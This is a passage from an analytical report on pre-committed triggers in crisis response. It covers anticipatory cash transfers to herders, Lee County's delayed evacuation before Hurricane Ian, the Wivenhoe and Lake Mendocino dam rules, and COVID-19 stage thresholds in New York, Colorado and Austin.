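Extreme winters in Mongolia can kill much of a herder's livestock. In *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in the Context of Weather Disasters*, Mogge, Roeckert and Kraehnert (2025) studied herders in the west of the country who received cash before the worst of the 2020–21 winter. The payments averaged $236, according to their trial registration, *Anticipatory humanitarian cash transfers in the context of weather disasters* (2025). Across all the herders, the cash had no detectable effect. Among those who started with small herds, recipients had more animals about seven months later, had invested more in their herds and ate more of their own livestock products.

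Humphrey and Kurtz treat this as a case in which early cash saved animals that later aid could not have saved. That may be right, but the trial had no group that received the same cash after the winter. The extreme conditions reached only a third of the study region, according to RWI's *From forecasts to action* (2026), a summary by the German research institute where the three researchers work. If the cash worked by protecting herds against the weather, it should have helped most where the winter was worst, but Mogge and colleagues found no such pattern. The trial may have been too small to detect one, or poorer herders may have benefited because they had more money to spend on their animals, regardless of the weather.

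A study in Somalia compared two ways of paying people early cash. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization paid 2,400 households ahead of a drought in 2024 and compared 1,600 recipient households with 1,600 others (FAO 2025). Humphrey and Kurtz report that households were randomly assigned to receive either $210 at once or $70 a month for three months. Both schedules improved food security, but only the lump sum significantly reduced livestock losses. FAO interprets this as evidence for paying before a hazard peaks. Humphrey and Kurtz instead point to the size of the payment, since $70 may not be enough to stock up on fodder or move a herd. The lump sum gave households more money at once and all of it sooner, so the comparison cannot separate these explanations.

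Humphrey and Kurtz report that in Niger, cash given before a forecast drought improved food security more than ordinary aid did, but protected people's livelihoods no better. *Cash and Cohesion in Crisis* (Weiffen, Baliki and colleagues, 2025) studied people in displacement camps in South Sudan who received cash around the time of floods. Some invested it in their shelters, which reduced theft by 18%, partly because they now had doors that locked.

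Humphrey and Kurtz suggest that early cash protects livelihoods when the threat is severe, the payment is large and people know what to do with it, and that otherwise it is just earlier aid. This fits the contrast between $400 in Nigeria and $41 in Bangladesh. But they describe the floods in Nepal and Bangladesh as relatively moderate, whereas Christian and colleagues describe severe flooding in both countries, with deaths in Nepal. The trials also differ in hazard, country, timing and comparison group. Only the Somali study deliberately varied the payment design, and Humphrey and Kurtz acknowledge that the studies were not set up to test their explanation.

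The Mongolian trial also offers some evidence on whether people change their behaviour because they expect help, as Kydland and Prescott's flood-plain argument would predict. Herders who count on aid might stop buying livestock insurance. *Charity hazard in climate adaptation*, a follow-up that used insurance records, reports no detectable drop in purchases among herders who had received the cash, though a small one remains possible. This is a weak test, however, because a single payment gives herders no assurance of aid the next winter.

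### What a test of the trigger would need

In these trials, the researchers compared early help with late help or with none. They did not compare an agency bound by a trigger with an agency that was free to help early if it chose. The results therefore bear mainly on the value of acting early, which is only one part of the value of committing to do so. Roughly,

value of commitment = (how often the plan leads to early action − how often officials would have acted early anyway) × gain from acting early − cost of extra false alarms.

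Suppose officials with a plan pay early in 95% of serious floods, and officials without one would pay early in 60%. The plan's benefit would then be 35% of the gain that Christian and colleagues measured, minus the cost of any extra false alarms. If officials without a plan would pay early in only 5% of floods, that share would be 90%. We can't tell from the trials which is closer to the truth.

Other evidence on this is indirect. According to the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, flood aid in Bangladesh used to arrive weeks or months after the flood, while in 2024 the triggers activated five days before the peak. But the new scheme also set money aside in advance and paid people by mobile phone, and an agency that did both could have paid early without a binding trigger. The comparison of strict and lenient bank supervisors does not isolate the effect of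 a trigger either, because both kinds worked under the same capital trigger.

In *Beyond 'Does it work?'* (2026), Humphrey and Kurtz note that most research on anticipatory action measures its effects on households, while donors also want to know whether it makes the whole system respond faster and at what cost. The Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action* reports that returns are often 1.5 to 2 times those of aid after a disaster, but that researchers calculate them in very different ways, which makes the estimates hard to compare.

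A direct test would give two sets of agencies the same forecasts, reserved money and lists of recipients. One set would have a binding trigger, and the other would decide at the time whether to act. Researchers would then record how often each acted, how early, and how often no flood followed. The trial would be slow because serious floods are rare. If each river reached its trigger one year in five, as the Jamuna does for its readiness stage, it would take 30 rivers ten years to produce about 30 activations in each set. A simulation would be quicker, since officials could work through years of past forecasts in an afternoon, but they would not be risking their budgets or careers.

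## What happens in evacuations and dam operations when the trigger is met?

Officials risk their budgets and careers in a real emergency, and some have left detailed records of what they did once a forecast crossed their threshold. Evacuation managers and dam operators plan backwards from the time the harm would arrive to find the last moment at which acting would still help.

### Counting back from clearance time

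An area's *clearance time* is how long it takes to empty. Lee County, on the south-west coast of Florida, counts it from the evacuation order until the last evacuee has either left the danger zone or reached a shelter, according to Lee County Emergency Management's *Evacuation Clearance Times for Lee County Explained* (2015). The latest safe time for the order is then

order time = arrival of dangerous conditions − clearance time − safety margin.

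Driving becomes unsafe once a hurricane's winds reach tropical-storm force, about 39 miles per hour, which happens well before the eye comes ashore. If those winds will arrive at 11 p.m. on Tuesday and a zone takes 20 hours to clear, the county must order the evacuation by 3 a.m. that day. Few people will leave at that hour, so in practice the county has to decide on Monday.

Clearance time depends on how many people leave and how far they go. In its 2015 leaflet, the county estimated that moving people to safety within its borders could take up to 41 hours, and moving them out of the region could take 89. Hurricane forecasts nearly four days ahead are poor, so a plan that relies on people leaving the region would mean evacuating the coast for many storms that go elsewhere.

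### Turning fire speed into a line on a map

Planners don't know where the next wildfire will start, so they can't count back from its arrival in quite the same way and instead convert time into distance. Firefighters often choose a visible feature, such as a ridge or a road, and warn a community to leave when the fire crosses it. In Colorado's Waldo Canyon Fire in June 2012, they used a ridge line above the Mountain Shadows neighbourhood (Li, Cova and Dennison, 2019, *Setting Wildfire Evacuation Triggers by Coupling Fire and Traffic Simulation Models*).

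In 2005 the geographer Thomas Cova and three colleagues proposed a way to compute the line from digital maps and a model of how fire spreads, as Li et al. (2015) recount. The method has three steps:

1. Divide the landscape into a grid and estimate how fast a fire would move from each cell to its eight neighbours, given the slope, vegetation and wind.
2. Convert these speeds into travel times between neighbouring cells.
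3. Start at the community and search outwards, tracing the fire's fastest routes in reverse, until the travel times add up to T, the time the community needs to get out.

The cells inside this limit form the trigger zone. A fire at the zone's edge would take about T to reach the first houses. Suppose a town needs two hours to evacuate, the wind blows from the west, and fire travels at 2 kilometres per hour with the wind and 0.2 against it. The edge is then 4 kilometres from the town on the west side and 400 metres from it on the east.

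Early versions of the method relied on a person's estimate of T, which Li and his co-authors replaced with a traffic simulation. They tested it on the small town of Julian, California, running it many times with random numbers of cars and departure times, and recorded when 95% of evacuees had reached safety. One scenario took 160 minutes, and doubling the number of trips raised this to 292. With a fire moving at 2 kilometres per hour, the trigger line would have to move from about 5.3 kilometres away to about 9.7. A town that grows without widening its roads therefore needs a new trigger even if the fire risk stays the same. Fryer, Dennison and Cova (2013), in *Wildland firefighter entrapment avoidance*, likewise found that evacuation travel time had the most influence on the size of trigger zones for firefighters leaving on foot, by engine or by bulldozer.

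A computed trigger line can run across open hillside where nobody would notice a fire crossing it. Li et al. (2017) point out that good trigger points are prominent, so decision-makers can easily detect the crossing. A commander might sensibly choose a ridge somewhat beyond the computed line, accepting a few more unnecessary evacuations for a trigger that is hard to miss. The line also depends on the weather that planners assumed, so if stronger wind doubles the fire's speed, residents have half as long to get out.

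Despite these limits, a trigger line's position already accounts for the clearance time, so nobody has to work out on the day how long the town can wait.

### Lee County's plan for storm surge

Lee County had a more elaborate trigger when Hurricane Ian approached in September 2022. Its main concern was storm surge, the seawater that a hurricane pushes ashore. The county's evacuation zones run from A, the most exposed, to E. The emergency plan of Lee County (2018) included a table showing which zones should evacuate for each combination of surge height and probability. Zone A should evacuate if there was a 10% chance of six feet of water, a 20% chance of five feet, a 40% chance of four or a 60% chance of three. By the cost-loss rule, acting on a 10% chance is worthwhile if the flood would cost at least ten times as much as the evacuation.

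The table was part of an effort to evacuate fewer people. Until 2010 the county had worked "just in case", preparing for a hurricane one category stronger than forecast and accepting that many people would leave unnecessarily. Then the National Hurricane Center, the federal forecasting agency, redrew its surge maps to show close to the worst case, which enlarged the danger zones and lengthened clearance times. After a review with 33 agencies, organisations and municipalities, the county switched to "just in time", which relied on forecasts of the actual storm. Its planners wrote that evacuating too many people could be as harmful as evacuating too few.

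One reason for that view was an estimate by Daniel Noah, a National Weather Service meteorologist, that a fifth of the six million people who fled Hurricane Irma in 2017 had not needed to, according to WGCU's *Did Lee County's "Just-in-Time" evacuation protocol for Hurricane Ian cost lives?*. But the new approach also used up lead time, because surge forecasts improve as a storm gets closer and the county's larger zones now took longer to clear.

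### From Sunday night to Wednesday afternoon

At 11 p.m. on Sunday 25 September, the National Hurricane Center forecast a surge of 4 to 7 feet along a stretch of coast that included all of Lee County's shoreline. The published range had no probability attached, so officials could not tell from their table alone whether the criteria had been met. But a forecast of up to 7 feet would be hard to reconcile with a less than 10% chance of 6 feet. Miller, Hilk and Devine (2022), in *Florida's Lee County ordered first evacuations more than a day after forecasts*, concluded that the storm had met the county's criteria that night.

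On Monday Lee County declared a local emergency but did not order anyone to leave. Charlotte, Sarasota, Manatee, Pinellas and Hillsborough counties, all further north, issued evacuation orders that day. Lee County's manager, Roger Desjarlais, told residents they could leave if they felt nervous.

Lee County issued its first evacuation order at 7 a.m. on Tuesday, for Zone A, part of Zone B and everyone in mobile homes. It issued two more that day as the forecast worsened, and the orders eventually covered 451,869 people, according to the county's *Hurricane Ian After-Action Report* (2023). At 6:30 p.m. the county sent a text message asking people to be in shelter, or to stay where they were, by 8 p.m. Ian made landfall on a barrier island in the county at 3:05 p.m. on Wednesday. *Tropical Cyclone Report Hurricane Ian* (Bucci, Alaka and colleagues, 2023) attributes 41 deaths in Florida to the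 surge, 36 of them in Lee County.

The first order came 32 hours after the forecast reached the threshold and 32 hours before landfall. Residents had much less than 32 hours to leave, because tropical-storm-force winds arrived before landfall. Bucci and her co-authors put the winds' arrival at Fort Myers Beach 48 hours after the first surge watch, or at about 11 p.m. on Tuesday. The table compares the time between each order and the arrival of those winds with the county's 2015 clearance times.

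| Area | Order on Tuesday | Time left before the winds | Clearance time, 2015 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zone A | 7:00 a.m. | 16 hours | 10 to 10.5 hours |
| All of Zone B | 8:45 a.m. | about 14 hours | 13 to 14 hours |
| Part of Zone C | 1:45 p.m. | about 9 hours | 19 to 20 hours |

On these figures Zone A had enough time, Zone B had almost none to spare, and Zone C had about half of what it needed. (The shortfall in Zone C was probably smaller, because the order covered only part of the zone.)

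A newer estimate, from a 2020 study by the regional planning council, put the clearance time for Zone A at 36 hours, according to WGCU, a local public broadcaster. To allow that much time, the county would have had to give the order by 11 a.m. on Monday, 20 hours before it did. The two estimates differ partly because the 2015 leaflet counts about 153,000 people and the study counts about 375,000. Whether the county missed its deadline for Zone A depends on which estimate is right.

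### The county's defence

The county's main defence was that the forecast had changed. For most of Monday, Ian seemed to be heading for Tampa Bay, well to the north. The surge forecast for Lee County did not rise sharply until Tuesday, when it reached 8 to 12 feet by late morning. Desjarlais said officials had considered an order on Monday but "given the uncertainty of the path, the timing just wasn't right".

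This explains the delay for Zones B and C better than the delay for Zone A. The county's table calls for evacuating only Zone A for a surge of up to seven feet, however likely, and adds Zone B only at eight feet or more. Tuesday's higher forecast was a good reason to widen the evacuation, but Zone A, the most exposed zone, had already reached its threshold on Sunday night under the lower forecast.

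Some officials relied on a different indicator, the "cone" on forecast maps that shows where a storm's centre may go. Cecil Pendergrass, who chaired the county commission, said the county was not yet in the cone 72 hours before the storm. The evacuation table did not use the cone, which covers only the path of the centre. Dangerous conditions often occur outside it, as GBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, explained. Bucci and her co-authors also found that the cone had contained the place of landfall in every forecast. Desjarlais had said on Monday that the county had been in the middle of the cone a few days earlier. He found this reassuring, since storms rarely do what forecasters expect so far ahead.

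Several of the county's designated shelters were schools that were open on Monday, so an official who ordered an evacuation would first have had to close them. With a readiness trigger like the one on the Jamuna, officials could have closed the schools on an earlier, less certain forecast.

Outside experts disagreed about the timing. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Evacuation orders, safety, and Florida's hurricane culture*, John Renne, who studies evacuation at Florida Atlantic University, said the decision seemed "reasonable". Had Ian continued towards Tampa, he said, extra cars from Lee County could have clogged the highways that people further north needed. A table for a single county leaves out this harm from a false alarm. Two former regional planners gave WGCU different views. Daniel Trescott thought residents had enough time, while Wayne Daltry said that under the old approach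 the islands would have been ordered to evacuate three days ahead, and the river and bay fronts two days ahead.

Fox 4's *Lee County defends Hurricane Ian evacuation plans* reports that county leaders stood by their decision a year later, pointing out that roads had stayed open and shelters had plenty of room. This suggests that people who tried to leave on Tuesday could, but it doesn't show whether more would have left with an extra day's notice. Some residents would have stayed whatever the county did, and nobody knows how many of the 36 who died were among them.

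### What the advisory wording allowed

The after-action report concluded that the timing of the orders "aligned" with the county's existing plans, even though the forecast had crossed the threshold 32 hours earlier. The plan's wording permits that conclusion. In its examples, a given forecast "would indicate the need" for an evacuation, but the decision belonged to the incident commander, in consultation with other officials. The table listed which zones to evacuate but not how soon, and a note above it says that it "does not address timing issues". A separate county document set out when to take each decision before a storm.

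An official could accept on Sunday night that Zone A needed to evacuate, wait until Tuesday for a better forecast, and still be following the plan. Nobody had to record a reason for waiting, because the plan treated waiting as a normal use of judgement. The plan was therefore advisory, in the sense used earlier, even though its trigger was very precise.

The county's public advice was firmer than its plan. Lee County Emergency Management's *Evacuation Zone A*, a leaflet for the zone's residents, warned that they would often have to leave for a named storm from the Gulf, and that the order would probably come early, while skies were still clear. A resident who relied on this advice could reasonably have concluded, when no order came on Monday, that the danger was small.

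The delay did come from a real dilemma, however. Lee County's *Emergency Resolution No. 22-10-01 Declaring an Evacuation Order* (2022) includes the emergency declaration from the day before, in which the county stated that forecasts could not accurately predict the storm's track as far ahead as an evacuation would need. To evacuate the whole county safely, officials therefore had to act before the forecast was accurate, and the 10% threshold in the table reflected that.

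The after-action report recommended that the county consider telling the public beforehand about the timing and thresholds that could lead to an evacuation order, which would make a delay easier to notice. But the emergency plan that Lee County (2024) adopted two years after Ian opens with a notice that it consists of "general guidelines", which staff may modify and which create no legally enforceable duty. Some of this is ordinary legal caution, since a county that promised to evacuate at a given forecast might be sued whenever it didn't.

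### Reservoirs and rule curves

Dam operators face a similar choice between acting early and waiting, but usually with tighter rules. When a reservoir is used for both water supply and flood control, keeping it full protects the supply but leaves less room for floodwater. A *rule curve* balances the two by limiting how much water the operator may store on each date. The limit is low in the wet season and rises as the flood danger passes. If a storm pushes the reservoir above the curve, the operator has to release the excess as soon as that is safe downstream.

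A traditional rule curve is a trigger-action plan whose threshold changes with the time of year. The indicator is the amount of water in the lake, which anyone can measure. Traditional rule curves ignore weather forecasts because engineers based them on records of past storms, at a time when forecasts were much worse. They protect against a large flood on any winter day, even when no storm is forecast.

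### Wivenhoe Dam and the Brisbane flood

Wivenhoe Dam lies upstream of Brisbane, the capital of the Australian state of Queensland. It holds drinking water up to 67 metres above sea level and leaves the space above that for floods. In January 2011 its operators had a manual with four graded strategies, and the choice among them depended mainly on how high the lake was likely to rise:

- W1 applied below 68.5 metres. The aim was to keep rural bridges open, and releases could reach 1,900 cubic metres per second.
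- W2 applied between 68.5 and 74 metres. It was a transition stage, with releases below 3,500.
- W3 applied over the same range of lake levels, but the priority was to keep water out of urban areas. Operators had to hold the river at Moggill, on the edge of Brisbane, to 4,000.
- W4 applied above 74 metres. The priority was then to save the dam itself, and releases had no upper limit.

The priorities change as the lake rises because small releases inconvenience a few people and preserve the storage, while a dam failure would be a catastrophe. But holding water back early in a flood to avoid submerging bridges uses up space that might protect houses later.

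The lake passed 68.5 metres on the morning of 8 January. Heavy rain continued, and on 11 January the operators moved to W4. Releases peaked that evening at about 7,500 cubic metres per second, and the river flooded thousands of properties in Brisbane and neighbouring Ipswich over the next two days.

The Queensland Floods Commission of Inquiry concluded in 2012 that the operators should have adopted strategy W3 on the morning of 8 January but did not do so until the evening of the 9th. Records from the flood did not clearly show which strategy was in force, and the commission had to reopen its hearings to settle the question. It also accepted expert evidence that the operators had come close to the best result possible under the manual, so departing from the plan for about a day and a half apparently did not make the flood much worse.

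More than 6,500 flood victims then sued over whether the operators should have released water earlier because of rainfall forecasts. The manual required the operators to predict lake levels using the "best forecast rainfall and stream flow information available at the time", but they had relied mainly on rain that had already fallen. The defendants argued that forecasts of how much rain would fall in the catchment were too unreliable to justify large releases, which could themselves flood people downstream. The victims argued that the forecasts were good enough to show that the dam would need more room.

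In 2019 a judge of the New South Wales Supreme Court found the operators negligent and held three bodies liable: the dam's owner, Seqwater; another water company, SunWater; and the state of Queensland. SunWater and the state settled for A$440 million. Seqwater appealed, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal ruled unanimously that the claimants had not proved that Seqwater was negligent. In 2022 Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

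The manual's thresholds were exact to half a metre, but the indicator was partly a prediction, and the manual did not specify how to make it. An operator who counted only fallen rain could choose a different strategy for the same lake than one who added the forecast. The argument over which of them would have been right ended only after eleven years and two contradictory judgments.

### Loosening the rule at Lake Mendocino

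Lake Mendocino, in northern California, had the opposite problem, a clear rule that wasted water. The US Army Corps of Engineers controls its flood releases under a rule curve from the 1950s. The curve limits storage to 68,400 acre-feet (about 84 million cubic metres) in winter and 111,000 acre-feet in late spring.

In December 2012 a storm raised the lake above its winter limit. The Corps released the excess, as the rule required, although no other large storm was in the forecast. Then the rain stopped, and 2013 became one of California's driest years on record. Farms and towns along the Russian River badly needed the water the Corps had released.

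The Corps, the local water agency and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography responded with *forecast-informed reservoir operations*. A computer takes dozens of equally plausible 15-day forecasts of the water flowing into the lake and calculates, for each day, the share in which the lake would rise too high. If that share exceeds a limit fixed in advance, the operators release water until the share falls back within the limit. The limit is strict for the next few days and looser for later ones, since the operators will have time to react if the outlook worsens.

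Starting in the winter of 2018–19, the Corps let operators rely on forecasts to keep extra water above the old curve, but only up to 11,650 acre-feet (about 14 million cubic metres). Releasing that much at a steady 50 cubic metres per second would take a little over three days, and forecasters can usually see a major storm coming that far ahead. The calculation is the same as for an evacuation, with drainage time in place of clearance time.

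The winter of 2019–20 was among the driest on record, but by its end the lake held over 11,000 acre-feet (about 19%) more water than it would have under the old rule. That winter provided little evidence about flood risk because there was no large flood to contain. Stronger evidence comes from simulations of past winters, in which the new method stored more water without markedly worsening floods downstream. The Corps later extended the arrangement for several more years while it worked on incorporating forecasts into the permanent manual, and its partners have studied the same approach for other dams in California.

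### Why officials followed some triggers and not others

Of these cases, the 2012 release from Lake Mendocino is the clearest example of following a trigger, and people later regretted it. The Corps released the water because the lake stood above a line on a chart, the date was in the wet season, and keeping the water would have required special permission. The Corps already controlled the gates, and nobody had to close a school or evacuate a town. In Lee County, officials had to turn a range of surge heights into a probability, decide how long they could wait, and then disrupt the lives of hundreds of thousands of people. The plan did not require them to explain a delay. The Wivenhoe case falls in between. Its operators had a measured lake level, but the method for predicting that level was disputed, and two of their strategies covered the same range.

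These differences occurred together, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Low cost alone might explain why the Corps complied. But the readiness and activation triggers on the Jamuna led to prompt payments even though real money was at stake. This suggests that a named team, a defined forecast and a prepared action can make people more likely to act despite the cost.

Both Lee County and the Corps moved, with good reason, from planning for the worst case to relying on forecasts. The Corps worked out how much extra water it could release within the forecast's lead time and made that amount the limit. Lee County relaxed its old rule without writing an equally firm deadline into the new table. It could, for instance, have required an evacuation order for Zone A at least 36 hours before tropical-storm-force winds if the top of the official surge range was six feet or more, unless the incident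 commander published a reason to wait. Under that rule, the order for Ian would have been due on Monday morning. The county would also have evacuated Zone A for some storms that turned away, and it would have had to decide beforehand how many such evacuations it would accept.

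## What did pandemic stages show about rigid triggers?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments adopted staged plans like the graded strategies at Wivenhoe Dam, but based on infection figures instead of the lake level. Each stage had its own restrictions, and a city or county moved between stages as the figures rose and fell. In November 2020, New York City and Colorado both reached the point where their plans called for drastic action, and they responded in opposite ways within a day of each other. New York City followed its plan and closed its schools, although the indicator was a poor guide to the risk inside them. Colorado changed its threshold for a stay-at-home order just as counties were reaching it. The World Bank's pandemic insurance failed in a third way, because its conditions were so strict that it paid late for COVID-19 and never paid for Ebola.

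### New York's 3% rule

In the summer of 2020, Mayor Bill de Blasio planned to reopen New York City's schools, the largest system in the country, while most other big cities kept theirs closed. Many parents doubted the buildings would be safe, and the teachers' union threatened to strike. The city therefore promised random testing in schools and a strict trigger: it would close every public school building if the citywide seven-day average of *test positivity*, the share of coronavirus tests that come back positive, reached 3%. The state's limit was 9%. According to Chalkbeat's *NYC school closures might be imminent. Is the city ready?*, people largely saw the trigger as a way to persuade families and teachers to return.

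On the morning of 18 November, the average stood at exactly 3.00%. De Blasio announced that afternoon that the buildings would close the next day, according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2020). The wording of the rule mattered at that value, because he had said in a radio interview five days earlier, also transcribed by the Mayor's Office, that schools would close if infection levels "went above three percent", and 3.00% is not above 3%. Late test results also changed each day's figure afterwards, so the city had to settle on the number it had that morning.

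New York State put the city's rate at 2.5%. The state grouped tests by the day results came in, while the city grouped them by the day people took them, which the city's health commissioner said gave a truer picture of the trend. State officials tried to get de Blasio to use their figure, but he declined, according to City & State's *Avoidable or inevitable*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Switching would probably have delayed the trigger by only a few weeks, since the state's figure could soon have passed 3% too.

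The choice of indicator was a more serious problem than the counting method. Only 0.19% of random tests inside the schools had come back positive. That figure isn't directly comparable with the citywide rate, which is pushed up because people who feel ill are more likely to seek a test, but it still suggested that the virus was not spreading widely in classrooms. The city did face a second wave, with 1,212 new cases a day, more than twice its warning level of 550, though hospital admissions were at 114, below the warning level of 200. But a rising citywide rate doesn't show that closing schools is the best response, and critics, including the New York Times editorial board, wanted the city to stop indoor dining first.

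De Blasio defended the closure as a matter of trust. He called the threshold a "social contract" and said families would have to believe the city again when it reopened the schools. The teachers' union also insisted on the threshold. Its president, Michael Mulgrew, told parents in *Our promise to you* that schools had reopened partly on the promise that they would close at 3%. He added that the union had suggested closing schools only in the parts of the city above 3%, but the mayor had wanted a single citywide trigger. De Blasio said the number had come from his health officials, not the union.

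Teachers and parents look ahead, like the house-builders on Kydland and Prescott's flood plain. If they had expected the mayor to abandon the threshold once it became inconvenient, fewer of them might have returned in the autumn. On that view, the schools could not have opened without the city accepting that it would have to close them when the threshold was reached. The argument is weaker because the city did not keep the rule afterwards.

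The plan had no stop rule, and when reporters asked on 18 November what would allow the schools to reopen, officials were still working it out. De Blasio admitted that this day had once "seemed far off". Eleven days later, when citywide positivity was 3.9%, he announced that the youngest pupils would return on 7 December, with weekly tests of a fifth of the people attending each school. In a CNN interview the next day, also transcribed by the New York City Mayor's Office, he explained that the city had chosen 3% before it knew how safe the schools would be. But he already had much of that evidence when he closed them, since he had quoted a school positivity of 0.16% on 13 November.

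The city replaced the threshold with local triggers it had been using since September, rather than with another single number. One case closed a classroom, and two or more unconnected cases could close a building. By early December the city had closed 2,075 classrooms and about 240 buildings under these triggers, according to Chalkbeat's *Could NYC school buildings shutter again?*. The triggers were based on infections in the building itself, which are much closer to the harm the city wanted to prevent. In January the state gave up its number too, when Governor Andrew Cuomo said it would not automatically close schools at 9%, according to the teachers' union, UFT (2021).

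### Colorado's dial

Colorado placed each of its counties on a coloured "dial". Governor Jared Polis set out its five levels in *Executive Order D 2020 235*, which he signed on 30 October 2020. The order described the criteria as "objective scientific metrics", such as new cases, test positivity and hospitalisations. At the top level, red, residents had to stay at home, with some exceptions. The order left some discretion, since a county "may" move between levels based on the metrics and after consultation with health officials.

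Eighteen days later, 52 of the 64 counties had case rates in the red range, above 350 new cases per 100,000 people over two weeks, according to Westword's *COVID-19*. Denver's rate was 1,103.8. The Colorado Sun (2020) reported that Denver and several other counties should already have been in lockdown under the existing criteria, and that roughly half the state's counties were close to it.

On 17 November, the day before de Blasio announced the school closure, Polis introduced a milder version of red. Restaurants had to stop serving indoors and people could no longer gather with other households, but shops and offices could stay open with limits on numbers. The stay-at-home order moved to a new level, purple. Fifteen counties entered the new red on 20 November, and none met the conditions for purple, according to Denver7, a local television station. A notice from the City of Colorado Springs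 still listed both red and purple under "Stay-at-Home", although red no longer included that order.

The change also replaced the indicator, so that a county would reach purple when its hospitals were nearly full, for instance at about 90% of their surge capacity, or critically short of staff. Hospital capacity is a late indicator, like the capital of a failing bank. People reach hospital some time after they catch the virus, so by the time the wards are nearly full, many of the next patients are already infected.

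Polis made the change because he feared the economic damage of another lockdown, Congress had not approved new relief for businesses and workers, and he hoped tighter restrictions short of a lockdown would be enough. He called a special session of the state legislature to provide more than $200 million in aid. An intermediate step also made sense because the old dial jumped from limited indoor dining at orange to staying at home at red. Statewide test positivity fell from 12.6% in mid-November to 6.0% on 26 December without a return to a general lockdown. We can't tell how much of this fall came from the new restrictions, or how many infections a stay-at-home order would have prevented.

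Polis could have added the intermediate step in October, or added it in November and kept the original stay-at-home trigger. Instead, he waited until counties had met the criteria and then tied those criteria to a weaker action, which gave people reason to expect that he would do the same again.

Polis did so six weeks later, announcing on Twitter on the night of 30 December that every red county could move down to orange on 4 January. According to The Colorado Sun (2021), 41 of the 64 counties did not meet the requirements for the move. Pitkin County had 1,751 cases per 100,000, five times the limit. Polis noted that cases had fallen for 13 days and that 73% of intensive-care beds were in use, which left some room. But CPR News' *Though Colorado Coronavirus Numbers Are Back On The Rise, Polis Surprises* (2020) reports that positivity had risen again since 26 December, and that the state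 had just found the first known American case of a more contagious variant.

County health officials learned of the decision only when it was announced. They had spent weeks building an inspection scheme that would let restaurants in red counties reopen, and the decision made much of that work useless. Mark Johnson, who ran public health in Jefferson County, complained of "arbitrary changes to the dial metrics". Criteria are published partly so that others can prepare, and they can't do that if the governor may override the criteria overnight.

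Planners can have good reason to change a threshold, since plans need updating as people learn more. But such updates can be hard to tell from evasion, and the same difficulty arises when AI developers revise their thresholds as their models improve. One useful check is whether the planners keep the same goal and can show why the old number no longer serves it. Austin, Texas, also changed its thresholds that autumn, and its case looks quite different.

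### Austin's thresholds

Austin used a staged alert system from May 2020. Yang, Sürer and colleagues (2021), in *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity*, explain how they derived its thresholds. The city's leaders agreed on the goals of keeping hospitals from being overwhelmed and minimizing time under costly restrictions.

The indicator was the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 admissions to the area's hospitals. Yang and colleagues rejected case counts because these depend heavily on how many people get tested, and deaths because these come weeks after infection. The number of patients in hospital is a better indicator but depends on how long each one stays. *Collaborative modeling key to improving outbreak response*, a commentary on related work in Austin, notes that admissions correlated strongly with hospital bed use a week or two later, while case counts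 correlated much less.

The thresholds came from a simulation of the epidemic in the Austin area, which had four stages: blue, yellow, orange and red. The method worked as follows:

1. Fit the simulation to local hospital data, to estimate how much each stage reduces the spread of the virus. Red, which stood for a stay-at-home order, cut it by 78% and blue by 51%.
2. Give each day a cost that rises tenfold with each stage, so a day costs 1 in blue, 10 in yellow, 100 in orange and 1,000 in red.
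3. Try out a set of thresholds on 300 simulated epidemics, each with different random events. The city moves to a stricter stage when admissions rise above a threshold and back when they fall below it, but stays in each stage for at least two weeks.
4. Discard any set of thresholds that lets patients exceed the intensive-care capacity of 331 beds in more than 5% of the epidemics. Of the sets that remain, choose the one with the lowest average cost.

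For the year from October 2020, this gave thresholds of 10 admissions a day for yellow, 20 for orange and 120 for red. Unlike the cost-loss rule, the method doesn't require anyone to put a price on an overwhelmed hospital. Leaders decide how much risk to accept, here 5%, and the computer finds the least costly thresholds that stay within it. Choosing the 5% and the tenfold costs still takes judgement, but people can see both numbers and argue about them before the emergency.

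Yang and colleagues then compared these thresholds with four alternatives on 300 new simulated epidemics. One alternative used the French government's thresholds, and another used criteria from the Harvard Global Health Institute.

| Plan | When red begins | Chance of exceeding intensive-care capacity | Median days in red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, as recommended | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
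| Only two stages (yellow and red) | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| Four stages, designed around all hospital beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 |
| French thresholds | 60% of intensive-care beds occupied by COVID-19 patients | 38% | 39 |
| Harvard criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

The French thresholds did worse than the recommended ones on both goals. They triggered red so late that hospitals often ran out of beds, and the city also spent longer in red, probably because the outbreak was larger by then. In the simulation, even red would not quite have stopped the epidemic from growing if nobody had been immune, so strict restrictions could not make up for a late start. The Harvard criteria were safe but kept the city in red three times as long as the recommended plan did. Removing the orange stage had an even larger effect, which supports Polis's view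 that an intermediate step can spare people a lockdown. These results depend on the simulation being right about Austin, and they don't show how the French plan performed in France.

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals lowered their estimate of intensive-care capacity from 331 beds to 200, because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. Yang and colleagues reran the calculation and found that the orange and red stages should begin earlier. Austin lowered the red threshold to 50 admissions a day shortly before Thanksgiving. Unlike Colorado, Austin tightened its trigger before admissions reached it, and for a reason that followed from its original goal. But to protect public trust, officials withheld the new thresholds from the public until admissions had begun to rise.

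The average reached 50 in mid-December, and the city declared red less than a week later, on 23 December (Sullivan, 2020, *Amidst COVID-19 Surge, Austin-Travis County Moves to Stage 5 Restrictions*). About 90 patients were then in intensive care, according to the television station KVUE. By 12 January there were almost 200, and the number peaked just below capacity. A trigger set at 60% of beds, as in the French plan, would not have been met on 23 December.

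The effect of the trigger itself is less clear. The simulation treated red as a stay-at-home order, but Austin only encouraged restaurants to close their dining rooms and recommended that shops limit their customers. The public may have responded to the warning, or the wave may have been about to peak anyway. Yang and colleagues also report that by March 2021 Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 in Texas as a whole, and that the Austin area had spent fewer days under certain state-ordered restrictions than any other area in the state. These comparisons are weak evidence because populations differ in age, wealth and much else. Mark Escott, the local health authority, and Steve Adler, then the mayor, also co-wrote the paper, so they were partly judging their own work.

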